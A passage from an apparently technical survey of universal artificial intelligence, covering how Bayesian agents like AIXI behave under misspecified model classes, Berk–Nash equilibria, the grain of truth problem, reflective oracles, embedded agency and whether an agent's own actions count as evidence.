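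The lasting prediction error also causes a lasting error in the agent's value estimate. The agent expects 0.6 per step from L but gets 0.55, so on-policy value convergence fails. This error can change which action the agent chooses. If ν₁ had 58% of the joint weight of ν₁ and ν₂, the agent would value R at 0.58. It would still choose L, expecting 0.6, although L actually yields less than 0.58.

### Ties and near ties

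If L pays with probability 0.5, all three candidates are equally wrong, with a relative entropy of 0.020 per step. Each win raises the log-odds against ν₃ by ln 1.5, about 0.405, and each loss lowers them by the same amount. Since wins and losses are equally likely, the log-odds follow a random walk without drift.

Such a walk reaches every level infinitely often, so the weight of ν₃ keeps rising above 0.99 and falling below 0.01 forever. The average wait for the next reversal is infinite. Leike and Hutter's limit on large swings of belief does not rule out these swings, because it is an average over the agent's own mixture, which gives probability 0 to the event that half of all steps are wins.

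Berk noted that the posterior need not converge when several candidates are equally close. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work out how extreme the weights become, using the same numbers: a fair coin, and two models with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 that start with equal weight. Both models keep more than 1% of the weight in 27% of data sets after 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% after a million. In the other data sets, one model has over 99% of the weight, although the tosses contain no evidence that either is better. The mixture then predicts a probability close to 0.4 or 0.6, while equal weights would give exactly 0.5.

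Near ties have the same effect for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with a 0.42 model, which is slightly closer to the fair coin and must eventually get nearly all the weight. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets, and the chance of this stays above 1% until toss 11,611. Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains why biologists often get probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees, sometimes for trees that contradict each other. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in published work in economics and neuroscience.

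Ties can also occur between parameters that make identical predictions. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that the posterior may still favor some of them over others if they form a continuum. In Jin's example, a worker explains a stalled career by ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The worker's model predicts two outcomes with means q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a constant between 0 and 1, and both actual means are 0. The model fits perfectly if the worker has no ability (q = 0), in which case c can take any value, or if the worker has ability and the circumstances cancel it exactly (q = c = d).

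No data can separate these explanations, but the posterior weight moves to the zero-ability explanation. After n observations, the parameters that still fit are roughly those with a relative entropy below 1/n. They form a strip about 1/√n wide around q = 0 and a patch with an area of about 1/n around the point q = c = d. For any smooth prior that is positive everywhere, the second explanation's share therefore shrinks like 1/√n, which is a factor of ten between 100 and 10,000 observations. Jin proves more generally that the posterior gives more weight to explanations that need fewer exact coincidences, and to those whose coincidences can hold less exactly.

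### Dependent percepts

Berk's argument works only if each candidate's average log-likelihood converges, which it may not do when percepts are dependent. Suppose L brings one win, then two losses, four wins, eight losses and so on, doubling each time. The share of wins then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each long run of wins, the candidates at 0.6 have nearly all the weight, and the next run consists entirely of losses. None of the three candidates is closest in the long run. A short program generates the sequence, so an agent with AIXI's class would soon predict it almost perfectly.

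Shalizi extends Berk's result to dependent data in which these averages do settle. The long-run relative entropy per step, which Shalizi calls the divergence rate, replaces D. Shalizi's example is the even process, a random sequence of zeros and ones in which ones come in blocks of even length. The candidates are Markov chains of every finite order, where a chain of order k predicts the next symbol from the last k symbols.

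No such chain is correct. The symbol after a run of ones depends on whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and a chain of order k cannot determine this once the run fills its memory. The run fills the memory on about 3% of steps for k = 10 and 0.1% for k = 20. Longer chains are always closer to the truth, so the class has no closest member. Under Shalizi's conditions, the total weight of all chains up to any fixed order tends to 0. The posterior keeps moving to longer chains, and its predictions can keep improving even though no chain is correct.

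Shalizi's conditions concern both the prior and the true process, so an agent that doesn't know its world cannot check them in advance. Properties of the prior alone do not seem to be enough to guarantee convergence, at least by these methods.

### What AIXI's class survives

AIXI's class leaves out only environments whose probabilities no program can approximate from below, such as a coin with an incomputable bias r. Most real numbers are incomputable, but this does not mean that Solomonoff's predictor fails on most coins.

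Suppose the true environment is a coin with an uncomputable bias r. No program in the class has exactly that bias, but some have computable biases as close to r as one likes. If r is near 1/2 and we write it to ten binary places, the error is below 1/1,024. This adds at most about 0.000002 nats of relative entropy per toss, or 2 nats over a million tosses, and the ten extra bits of program add about 7 nats to the total. Over a longer history, a candidate with more binary places does better. The total relative entropy grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses, so the average prediction error tends to 0.

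In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter proves a general version. Let ρ be any computable predictor, such as a mixture over all possible biases. The universal mixture dominates ρ, so in every environment μ, computable or not,

Dₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ Dₙ(μ, ρ) + K(ρ) · ln 2, up to a constant.

If any computable predictor does well in an incomputable environment, the universal mixture does nearly as well there.

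However, strong merging is no longer guaranteed because, as Leike points out, the universal mixture gives probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly r. Almost weak merging still holds, and it is enough for an agent with a bounded horizon to learn the value of its own policy on average over time.

A harder test is a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. When the predictor is the universal mixture M, this sequence is incomputable and so outside the class, and guessing the more probable bit is wrong at every step.

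M's probabilities do much better than its guesses. M gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits at most 2⁻ⁿ. A fair coin is among the candidates, so by dominance M also gives them at least a fixed fraction of 2⁻ⁿ. Together, these bounds force M's probability for the actual bit to tend to 1/2. M dominates every computable predictor, so no computable predictor can give these bits more than a fixed multiple of the 2⁻ⁿ that a fair coin gives them.

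For an agent, the guesses can matter more than the probabilities. If it gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess and always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M, an environment that always produces the other bit gives it no reward, while random guessing would average 1/2 per step. Such an environment needs access to M, which is hard to arrange in an ordinary world but easier in one that contains another agent of the same kind.

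### The speed prior

Computable predictors must give up some of this generality. The speed prior keeps slow programs in the class but divides each program's weight by its running time, so slow programs lose weight as the history grows, even when all their predictions are correct.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program needs n² steps to print the first n symbols of a deterministic sequence. Its weight after n symbols is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/n². Each mistake at least halves the mixture's probability, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 + 2 log₂ n mistakes, or about 1,040 for a million symbols. Under the universal prior, the bound stays at about 1,000. Here it grows without limit, but slowly enough that the share of steps with mistakes still tends to 0.

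If the program needs 2ⁿ steps, the limit is 1,000 + n, which exceeds the number of predictions and so guarantees nothing. The speed prior thus behaves like a prior over a smaller class.

### When a wrong model selects its own data

Berk's theorem takes the source of the data as given. But an agent's actions help determine its data, so which candidate is closest may depend on the agent's actions, which in turn depend on its beliefs.

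Esponda and Pouzo define a steady state of this loop, a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a single agent, it consists of a policy and a belief that meet two conditions:

- The policy is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, averaged over actions in proportion to how often the policy takes them.

They prove that if a Bayesian agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The definition also covers games between several players. Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the players' models are correct and the data identify a single distribution.

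Their example of an instructor shows how a false belief can sustain itself. A student performs twice, with each score drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. After the first score, s, the instructor praises or criticizes the student. The instructor wants a high second score but loses reputation worth κ times the size of s for criticizing an above-average performance or praising a below-average one. Feedback has no effect on the second score, so honesty is best. But the instructor's model omits regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme score to be followed by a more ordinary one. In this model, the second score is s plus a constant that depends on the feedback, plus noise.

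When κ = 1.81, the instructor in equilibrium criticizes every score up to one standard deviation above average, or 84% of all performances. Scores after criticism are on average 0.29 higher than the criticized scores, because the instructor mostly criticizes low scores. Scores after praise are on average 1.53 lower than the praised scores. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and the difference of 1.81 equals the penalty for criticizing a score of 1. When the instructor criticizes more good performances, only the very best scores receive praise, and the average fall after those is largest.

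A wrong model can also undermine itself. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the lower price and 2 at the higher, so average revenue is 68 or 20, and the right price is 2. The seller assumes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, lie outside these limits.

1. If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales at that price perfectly, but it also predicts a revenue of 100 at the higher price, so the seller switches.
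2. If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting pair predicts more revenue at 2, so the seller switches back.
3. The only equilibrium is a mixture. The seller charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods, believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, and expects a revenue of 66.67 at either price.

Agents that randomize by design can go wrong in both ways. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling with two arms and two models, both of which may be wrong. When the models recommend different arms, exactly three patterns are possible. Suppose model 1 gives the arms mean rewards of 1 and 0, model 2 gives them 0 and 1, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The agent is then sure that exactly one arm is good.

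| True means (arm 1, arm 2) | Model supported by data from each arm | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.9 | the one that recommends that arm | settles on one arm, possibly the worse |
| 0.9, 0.2 | model 1 for both arms | settles on arm 1 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | the one that recommends the other arm | alternates for ever, with arm 1 on 75% of steps |

If both arms are good, the agent can settle permanently on whichever arm pulls ahead first, and it loses 0.3 per step if that is arm 1. If both are poor, each arm in turn does worse than expected, so the weights never settle and the agent loses 0.05 per step on average. In both cases regret grows in proportion to time, whereas Thompson sampling would have sublinear regret in this bandit if one of its models were correct. Dai and colleagues also find that, under mild symmetry, permanent fluctuation among all the models becomes harder to sustain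 as the class grows. Large classes should therefore more often end with one model, or with a few that keep alternating.

Jin shows that such cycles can persist even when some parameter is exactly right, if other parameters fit the data from a particular action equally well with fewer coincidences. The set of true parameters for which this happens has prior probability 0.

### MC-AIXI-CTW, a deliberately narrow class

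Any AIXI-like agent that runs on a real computer must use a class of environments small enough to compute with. Veness and colleagues built one of the first such agents, MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with a search that samples possible futures, and AIXI's mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, which Kim and Lee later used in their comparison.

A context tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. The number of bits it uses can depend on their values, up to a maximum depth D. For example, it may use only the last bit if that bit is a 0, but the last two if it is a 1. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to one such context and stores counts of how often a 0 or a 1 has followed it. There are 458,330 such trees of depth five or less, and the number roughly squares with each further level.

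The agent can still average over all of them, because the trees share their parts. Each node above the maximum depth stores

P = ½ · (probability if the tree stops here) + ½ · (P of one branch) · (P of the other branch).

A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes along one path. Each decision to stop or branch multiplies a tree's weight by 1/2, so smaller trees get more weight. This keeps some of the universal prior's preference for simplicity with a tiny fraction of the computation.

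Context trees of bounded depth are adequate for worlds where the recent past contains everything relevant, but wrong for many others. In the even process, where 1s occur in runs of even length, a context tree of depth ten can't track whether a run of ten or more 1s is odd or even so far. A Markov chain of order ten has the same problem, although a program with one bit of memory would suffice. More data improve the counts at the leaves but don't give the tree that memory.

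Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes and simple games, and on a version of Pac-Man in which it sees only part of the board. In Pac-Man it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. This may be because the right model was missing from the class, but the planner's short horizon and limited training could also explain it.

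### Testing a class from the inside

The agents in these examples never consider that their models may be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes this explicit for Berk–Nash equilibrium, where only the outside analyst considers this possibility. The posterior also doesn't show that the true environment is outside the class. When L's average reward is 0.55, the combined weight of the candidates that put it at 0.6 rises towards 1 while evidence against the entire class accumulates.

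An agent can get a warning that the true environment may be outside its class by comparing its mixture ξ with a rival predictor ρ from outside the class. It tracks the ratio ρ(e)/ξ(e) and raises an alarm if the ratio ever reaches 1,000. By Ville's inequality, the chance of an alarm is at most 1/1,000 if the percepts come from ξ. If they come from a candidate with prior weight 0.3, the chance is at most 1/300.

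For L, a natural rival is Laplace's rule, which puts the probability of a win at (wins + 1)/(steps + 2). When the true probability is 0.55, this rival gains 0.005 nats per step on the mixture, minus a logarithmic penalty for having to learn the bias. This typically triggers the alarm after about 2,000 steps. By then, the posterior weight of ν₃ is below 10⁻³⁰, so the agent is almost certain of a value that the same data refute.

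Each rival detects only the errors it can exploit. Suppose L repeats the sequence win, win, loss, win, loss. The frequency of wins is 0.6, and the average log-loss is exactly what the agent would expect from a coin with that bias, so Laplace's rule detects no error. A rival that includes a 50-bit program for the pattern would reach the threshold after about 62 steps. The best general rival is the universal mixture, but it is incomputable, so a real agent can only try a limited list of rivals.

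Checks on averages can also fail because fitting the model may already have made those averages agree. The instructor's beliefs exactly match the average change after praise and after criticism. Their error would show in the relation between the first score and the change, since the lowest scores rise most. The seller's expected revenue of 66.67 is also the true average, (35 × 68 + 20)/36. The error shows only in sales at each price, where the seller expects 33.3 sales at a price of 2 and 6.7 at a price of 10, against true averages of 34 and 2.

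An alarm also does not give the agent a replacement for its beliefs, unless the rival is good enough to join the class. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that the weights of false models can still be useful for prediction as long as nobody takes them too seriously, but an agent that plans with those weights does take them seriously. One alternative is to plan with a set of distributions instead of a single mixture.

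No test can check the agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Esponda and Pouzo note that only the limits of the class restrict these beliefs, because their condition weights each action by how often the policy takes it. Suppose L gives a reward of 0.6, exactly as ν₁ and ν₂ predict, and R actually gives 0.9 at every step. Both candidates are wrong about R, one slightly and the other completely, but both will pass every test on a history that contains only L.

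## Environments that contain the agent or other learners

An opponent that always does the opposite of what the universal mixture predicts lies outside AIXI's class, because it needs access to the mixture. A second AIXI has that access, so when two AIXI agents share a world, each faces an environment that none of its candidate programs describes.

AIXI's candidates are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The mixture ξ can also be approximated this way, but AIXI's policy cannot, because the policy also has to find the action with the highest value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not even limit computable, so no algorithm can produce guesses that always settle on AIXI's next action. If the agent's percepts depend on another AIXI's choices, the true environment has weight w(μ) = 0, and the theorems no longer guarantee that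 the agent's predictions or value estimates converge.

Agents with less computing power have the same problem. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 programs and lets each run for a million steps per percept. Predicting one percept takes it about a billion steps, so an opponent that runs the same algorithm is too slow to be among its candidates. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the algorithm then takes about a trillion. MC-AIXI-CTW has similar difficulty predicting a copy of itself, because the copy's choices depend on counts from the whole history, while a context tree uses only the most recent bits as context.

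In the last section's examples, a designer could have fixed the model class by adding the right model. Here the class lacks a model of the agent itself, and adding any model to the class also changes the agent.

### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 what learners would gain if each one's hypothesis class included the others' policies. They studied infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' actions, but does not know the others' policies. Each player gives positive prior weight to the policies the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, and plays a best response to its beliefs.

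In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. A Nash equilibrium is the case where ε is zero. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, with probability 1, the probabilities of future play eventually come close to those of some ε-Nash equilibrium. Their proof starts from merging, which means that each player's predictions about the others become accurate. A best response to accurate predictions is close to a best response to the others' real behaviour.

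The hard part is to find a class that lets every player satisfy the assumption at once. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here is a version with specific payoffs to the row player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.55 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the class contains, for every step t, a policy πₜ that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains a policy that never defects first. A player who is sure that the other uses π₁₀ does best to defect one step earlier, using π₉. For any prior over this class, the Bayes-optimal policy is also in the class. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

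The next policy to add is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last action. With a discount factor of 0.7, the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, a policy that is not in the class. Alternating is worth 0.59, compared with 0.55 for constant cooperation and 0.37 for constant defection.

One could add that policy as well, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why each such repair can create the need for another. A larger class gives the other player a different mixture, which can change its best policy, and the new best policy may be missing from the first player's class. Adding it changes the first player's mixture, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it must already contain the agents that plan with it.

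Several results suggested that no interesting class of this kind exists. They are easiest to understand in matching pennies, where each of two players shows one side of a coin. Player 1 gets 1 if the sides match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. If both players chose definite actions and had learned to predict each other, each would win every round, which is impossible. At least one player must therefore randomize, but a Bayes-optimal player can randomize only when both actions have exactly the same value.

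John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a range of repeated games including this one, no class of policies meets four conditions together:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every stochastic policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the stochastic policy gives more than some fixed probability.
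- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001 by adding small random amounts, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the payoffs. Exact ties then have probability 0, so rational players almost never randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which overcame these obstacles. An oracle is an imaginary component that a program can query, and it can give answers that no algorithm could compute. A halting oracle, for instance, determines whether a program ever stops, but it covers only programs that don't use an oracle. Questions about programs that use the halting oracle require a stronger oracle, and questions about programs that use the stronger oracle require one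 stronger still. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy because it answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

A query asks whether a randomized program T, run on an input x with access to this oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer either way, or at random.

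Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5. Between these values it may give any answer, but the stricter version of the definition requires it to switch from yes to no at a single number q, such as 0.4. A program can find q by repeatedly halving the interval and treat T as if it output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. In this way, the oracle turns every semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

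The obvious threat is a program T that queries whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

1. If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no.
2. If the oracle always answers no, T always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.
3. If the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. That is the borderline case, in which the oracle may answer at random.

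No other answer is consistent. If the oracle returned yes with probability 0.6, T would output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would have to return no every time. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle must return yes with probability 0.7, so that T outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

The original proof that a single oracle can answer all queries consistently is not constructive. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates such an oracle. At stage k, it considers the first k queries and rounds the answer probabilities to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the programs for k steps and checks that the answers fit the results. It refines these answers at the next stage, or goes back and tries others if no refinement works. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising any given stage. The oracle is therefore limit computable. Leike and colleagues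 also prove that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers hide too much information.

### How the class comes to contain its own agents

Leike and colleagues take as their hypothesis class all environments that a randomized program can generate with access to one fixed reflective oracle. They show that the Bayes-optimal agent for this class is also a randomized program with access to that oracle.

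1. A program can list the whole class, because every program with oracle access defines a proper environment once the oracle has filled in its missing probability. The mixture over the class is again in the class.
2. For any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can calculate the optimal value of each action as precisely as it likes. Discounting limits how much the distant future can add.
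3. Precise estimates are not enough to choose an action. If two actions are exactly tied, the program could refine its estimates for ever without finding out. The agent therefore uses a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of α − value of β + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2.
4. If α is worth 0.7 and β 0.6, the probability is 0.55, the oracle has to say yes, and the agent takes α. If they are tied, the oracle may say anything, but then both actions are optimal.

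AIXI's usual class of environments contains its own mixture, but an environment that contains AIXI falls outside the class because AIXI chooses its actions exactly. If the class is defined with a reflective oracle, it includes the environment each agent faces when several Bayes-optimal agents play a computable game. The true environment μ then has positive prior weight w(μ), so on-policy value convergence holds again.

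The third step also explains where random behaviour comes from. In matching pennies between agents that know each other's policies, each agent asks the oracle which action is better. If the oracle gave a definite answer for one agent, the other would exploit it. With a short horizon, the oracle's answers are consistent only if both agents choose each side half the time. Leike and colleagues prove that every computable game has policies of this kind that are each optimal given the others, and so form a Nash equilibrium.

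Kim and Lee's AIQI gets its grain of truth from the same construction.

### Learning to play known games

The equilibrium result concerns agents that already know each other's policies and have nothing to learn, so it does not answer Kalai and Lehrer's question about players who start with only a prior. The 2016 paper said that an answer followed immediately. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper neither fully formulated nor proved that answer, and they supply the proof.

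The missing piece was a policy ζ in the class that dominates every other policy in it, as the mixture ξ dominates every candidate environment. A plain weighted average would work if the prior weights summed to 1, but simplicity weights usually sum to less. Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that uses the oracle to look up the probabilities the program itself has assigned to the past, and divides by them when it updates. This is not circular, because the program looks up only shorter histories and never has to simulate itself.

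If every player models each of the others as ζ and plays the best response the oracle supplies, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold in any computable repeated game. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, impatient players end up choosing each side about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this striking because Bayesian decision theory never requires a player to randomize.

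The new class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it violates the third condition. It contains a policy that at step t takes the action that, according to the oracle, the t-th program in the list is less likely to take. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere in that list, so this policy gives probability 0 to at least one action that the deterministic policy takes.

Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that the class is countable, so arbitrary real-number changes to the payoffs cannot occur in it. They add that the oracle can adjust the mixture enough to make the values of two actions exactly equal, because it assigns the missing probability of programs that sometimes run forever without an output. The reply is valid, but it depends on a feature with no obvious counterpart in physical players, whose payoffs and calculations always contain some noise.

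### Unknown games

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues let two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game or that there is another player. Agent 1's dogmatic prior favours repeating the sequence α, α, β forever, and agent 2's favours always playing α. Each agent expects a reward of 0 forever if it deviates.

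Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and agent 2 wins one third. Both learn to predict these results correctly, so neither changes its strategy. Yet agent 1 could win every round by always playing α, and agent 2 could win every round by playing β, β, α. A player who knew the payoffs would never accept winning only a third of the rounds, because it could win half on average against any opponent by tossing a coin. The agents give positive weight to the true environment, but they fail for the same reason that AIXI never tried R.

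Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it keeps testing the policies that would be best in other candidate environments. Its guarantee of asymptotic optimality in mean also holds in games.

1. From agent i's point of view, the game and the other agents together are one environment. This environment is in the class if the game and the other policies are.
2. The expected gap between the optimal value in that environment and the value of agent i's policy tends to 0.
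3. The probability of a large gap therefore tends to 0 too. If the expected gap is 0.001, the chance of a gap of 0.05 or more is at most 2%.
4. This holds for each agent, so the probability that all of them are playing ε-best responses tends to 1.

The theorem covers every computable game with finitely many players, including competitive, cooperative and non-repeated games. For the argument to apply to agents that face each other, Thompson sampling must belong to the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it does if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision. They could not extend this to the usual simplicity weights, because an agent that samples from weights that sum to less than 1 will sometimes draw nothing. They also extend the oracle to more than two symbols and to different types of symbol, so that one oracle can complete both action and percept probabilities.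 Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so the resulting strategies are too.

This result is limited in two ways. First, the agents do not learn how the others would respond to actions that nobody takes, so their behaviour need not be optimal after histories that never occur. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the environment is unknown. Second, as with traps, the best response is relative to the current history, so players count as in equilibrium even if one player's experiment has permanently reduced everyone's reward to 0.

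All the players must also use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they resolve borderline cases differently. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to see how to justify it for people in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The shared oracle accounts for much of the coordination in these theorems, since it selects one consistent set of mutual predictions from the many possible.

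### An agent inside the world it models

The agents described so far, even those with a reflective oracle, are separate from their environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person who plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, without suspecting that the game is running the player. AIXI's environments can respond to its actions, but nothing in them can overwrite its policy. A real machine is different because its computations run on the same physics as its surroundings.

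In 2015, Soares posed the corresponding problem of induction, in which an agent must infer from its sensory data a universe that contains and computes the agent. In Solomonoff's version, the predictor is separate from the source of the sequence and can use unlimited computation to study it, whereas in Soares's version the predictor is smaller than the universe and is part of what a hypothesis must describe.

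Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 survey *Embedded Agency* treats this as one of several connected difficulties. A real agent has no fixed boundary with defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than its world, can reason about and change itself, and consists of parts that may work against each other. To address the circularity of agents that model each other, reflective oracles give every agent unlimited computation, so they do not show how a small agent should model a large world. One proposal for that problem is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

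The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let the candidate programs generate the actions as well as the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts, as if one program had generated all of it. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history, updates the programs' weights as it would after any other symbol, and predicts the next percept.

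Researchers had long assumed, usually without proof, that joint AIXI fails. The concern is misspecification. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximizing value, not by sampling from its mixture, so its class may contain no program that generates the history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary chose them. Their simple test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and the percept always equals the action.

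AIXI learns this environment whatever actions it takes, because its mixture takes the actions as given and contains the copying rule with positive weight. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1.

When a mixture weights programs by how well they predict actions as well as percepts, the actions can interfere with learning the percepts. For example, a hypothesis in which the actions are fair coin tosses and the percepts copy them loses half its probability with each action. After 20 actions, it has lost a factor of about a million relative to a rival program that predicted all 20 actions and percepts correctly but will get the next percept wrong. In AIXI's mixture, the rival would not gain this advantage,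 because predicting actions does not increase a program's weight.

This negative result does not settle whether joint AIXI fails on its own actions, because the harmful action sequence is not computable and joint AIXI might never produce anything like it. The failure depends on programs that stop producing output. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to sum to 1 at each step, it learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

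Another mixture keeps the same joint programs but changes their weights only in response to percepts. It dominates AIXI's own mixture, so it inherits AIXI's guarantees, including the one for the copying environment. It thus avoids joint AIXI's known failure by not treating the agent's own actions as evidence. Whether agents should treat their own actions as evidence in general is disputed.

### Whether an agent's own actions are evidence

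In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents hold beliefs about universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agents update on both, so an action can be evidence about the environment if the environment contains something similar to the agent, such as another copy of the same AI model.

The standard example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near copy. Suppose the agent considers four universes, in each of which the other player's action is fixed:

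| Universe | Prior weight | The agent's action | The other player's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | cooperate | cooperate |
| B | 0.45 | defect | defect |
| C | 0.05 | cooperate | defect |
| D | 0.05 | defect | cooperate |

If the agent treats its action as evidence, cooperating leaves only A and C, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50. Defecting leaves only B and D and is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so the agent cooperates.

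If the agent treats its action as an intervention, the weights don't change, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 whichever action the agent takes. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.275 and defecting 0.55, so the agent defects. Philosophers call the first approach evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. Two copies of the agent earn 0.55 each if they reason evidentially and 0.1 each if they reason causally. With these payoffs, the evidential agent cooperates whenever it expects the other player to match its action with a probability above 0.69.

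The paper also argues that a universal prior produces such correlations by itself. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only a little over 1,000. The prior therefore strongly favours universes with copies. The paper proves that a simplicity prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

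Self-prediction needs its own grain of truth, because the universe the agent is learning about includes the agent. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI (2023), predicts its future actions with a mixture over policies, but its designers assumed without proof that the mixture contained its own policy. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle provides a class of policies that does contain it. Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. For agents whose beliefs combine the two, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the oracle construction and adds an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can use. It proves that such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the others'.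 Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

The danger of the evidential answer is the one from the earlier example of the dangerous button: the agent may read too much into its own choice. Consider an agent that starts with weights of 0.375 for ν₁ and 0.625 for ν₂, and believes that agents like itself take R with probability 0.9 in ν₁ and 0.1 in ν₂. If it counts its action as evidence, taking R raises the weight of ν₁ to

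0.375 × 0.9 / (0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1) = 0.84.

R is now worth 0.84 and L 0.6, so the agent takes R without having observed anything about it. That inference would be sound if something had shaped the agent's inclinations to suit its world, as evolution shapes an animal's instincts. But if the agent acts on this calculation, it takes R in both environments, so the figures 0.9 and 0.1 are wrong. With a grain of truth, its predictions of its own behaviour would become accurate in time, but in ν₂ it would already have lost everything by taking R once.

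Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, gives the opposite answer while using a similar class. Each hypothesis is again a program that generates both actions and observations. The agent's own actions, however, never change the weights:

w(ν | h) is proportional to w(ν) · Π ν(oₖ | earlier history, aₖ), multiplied over the observations oₖ so far.

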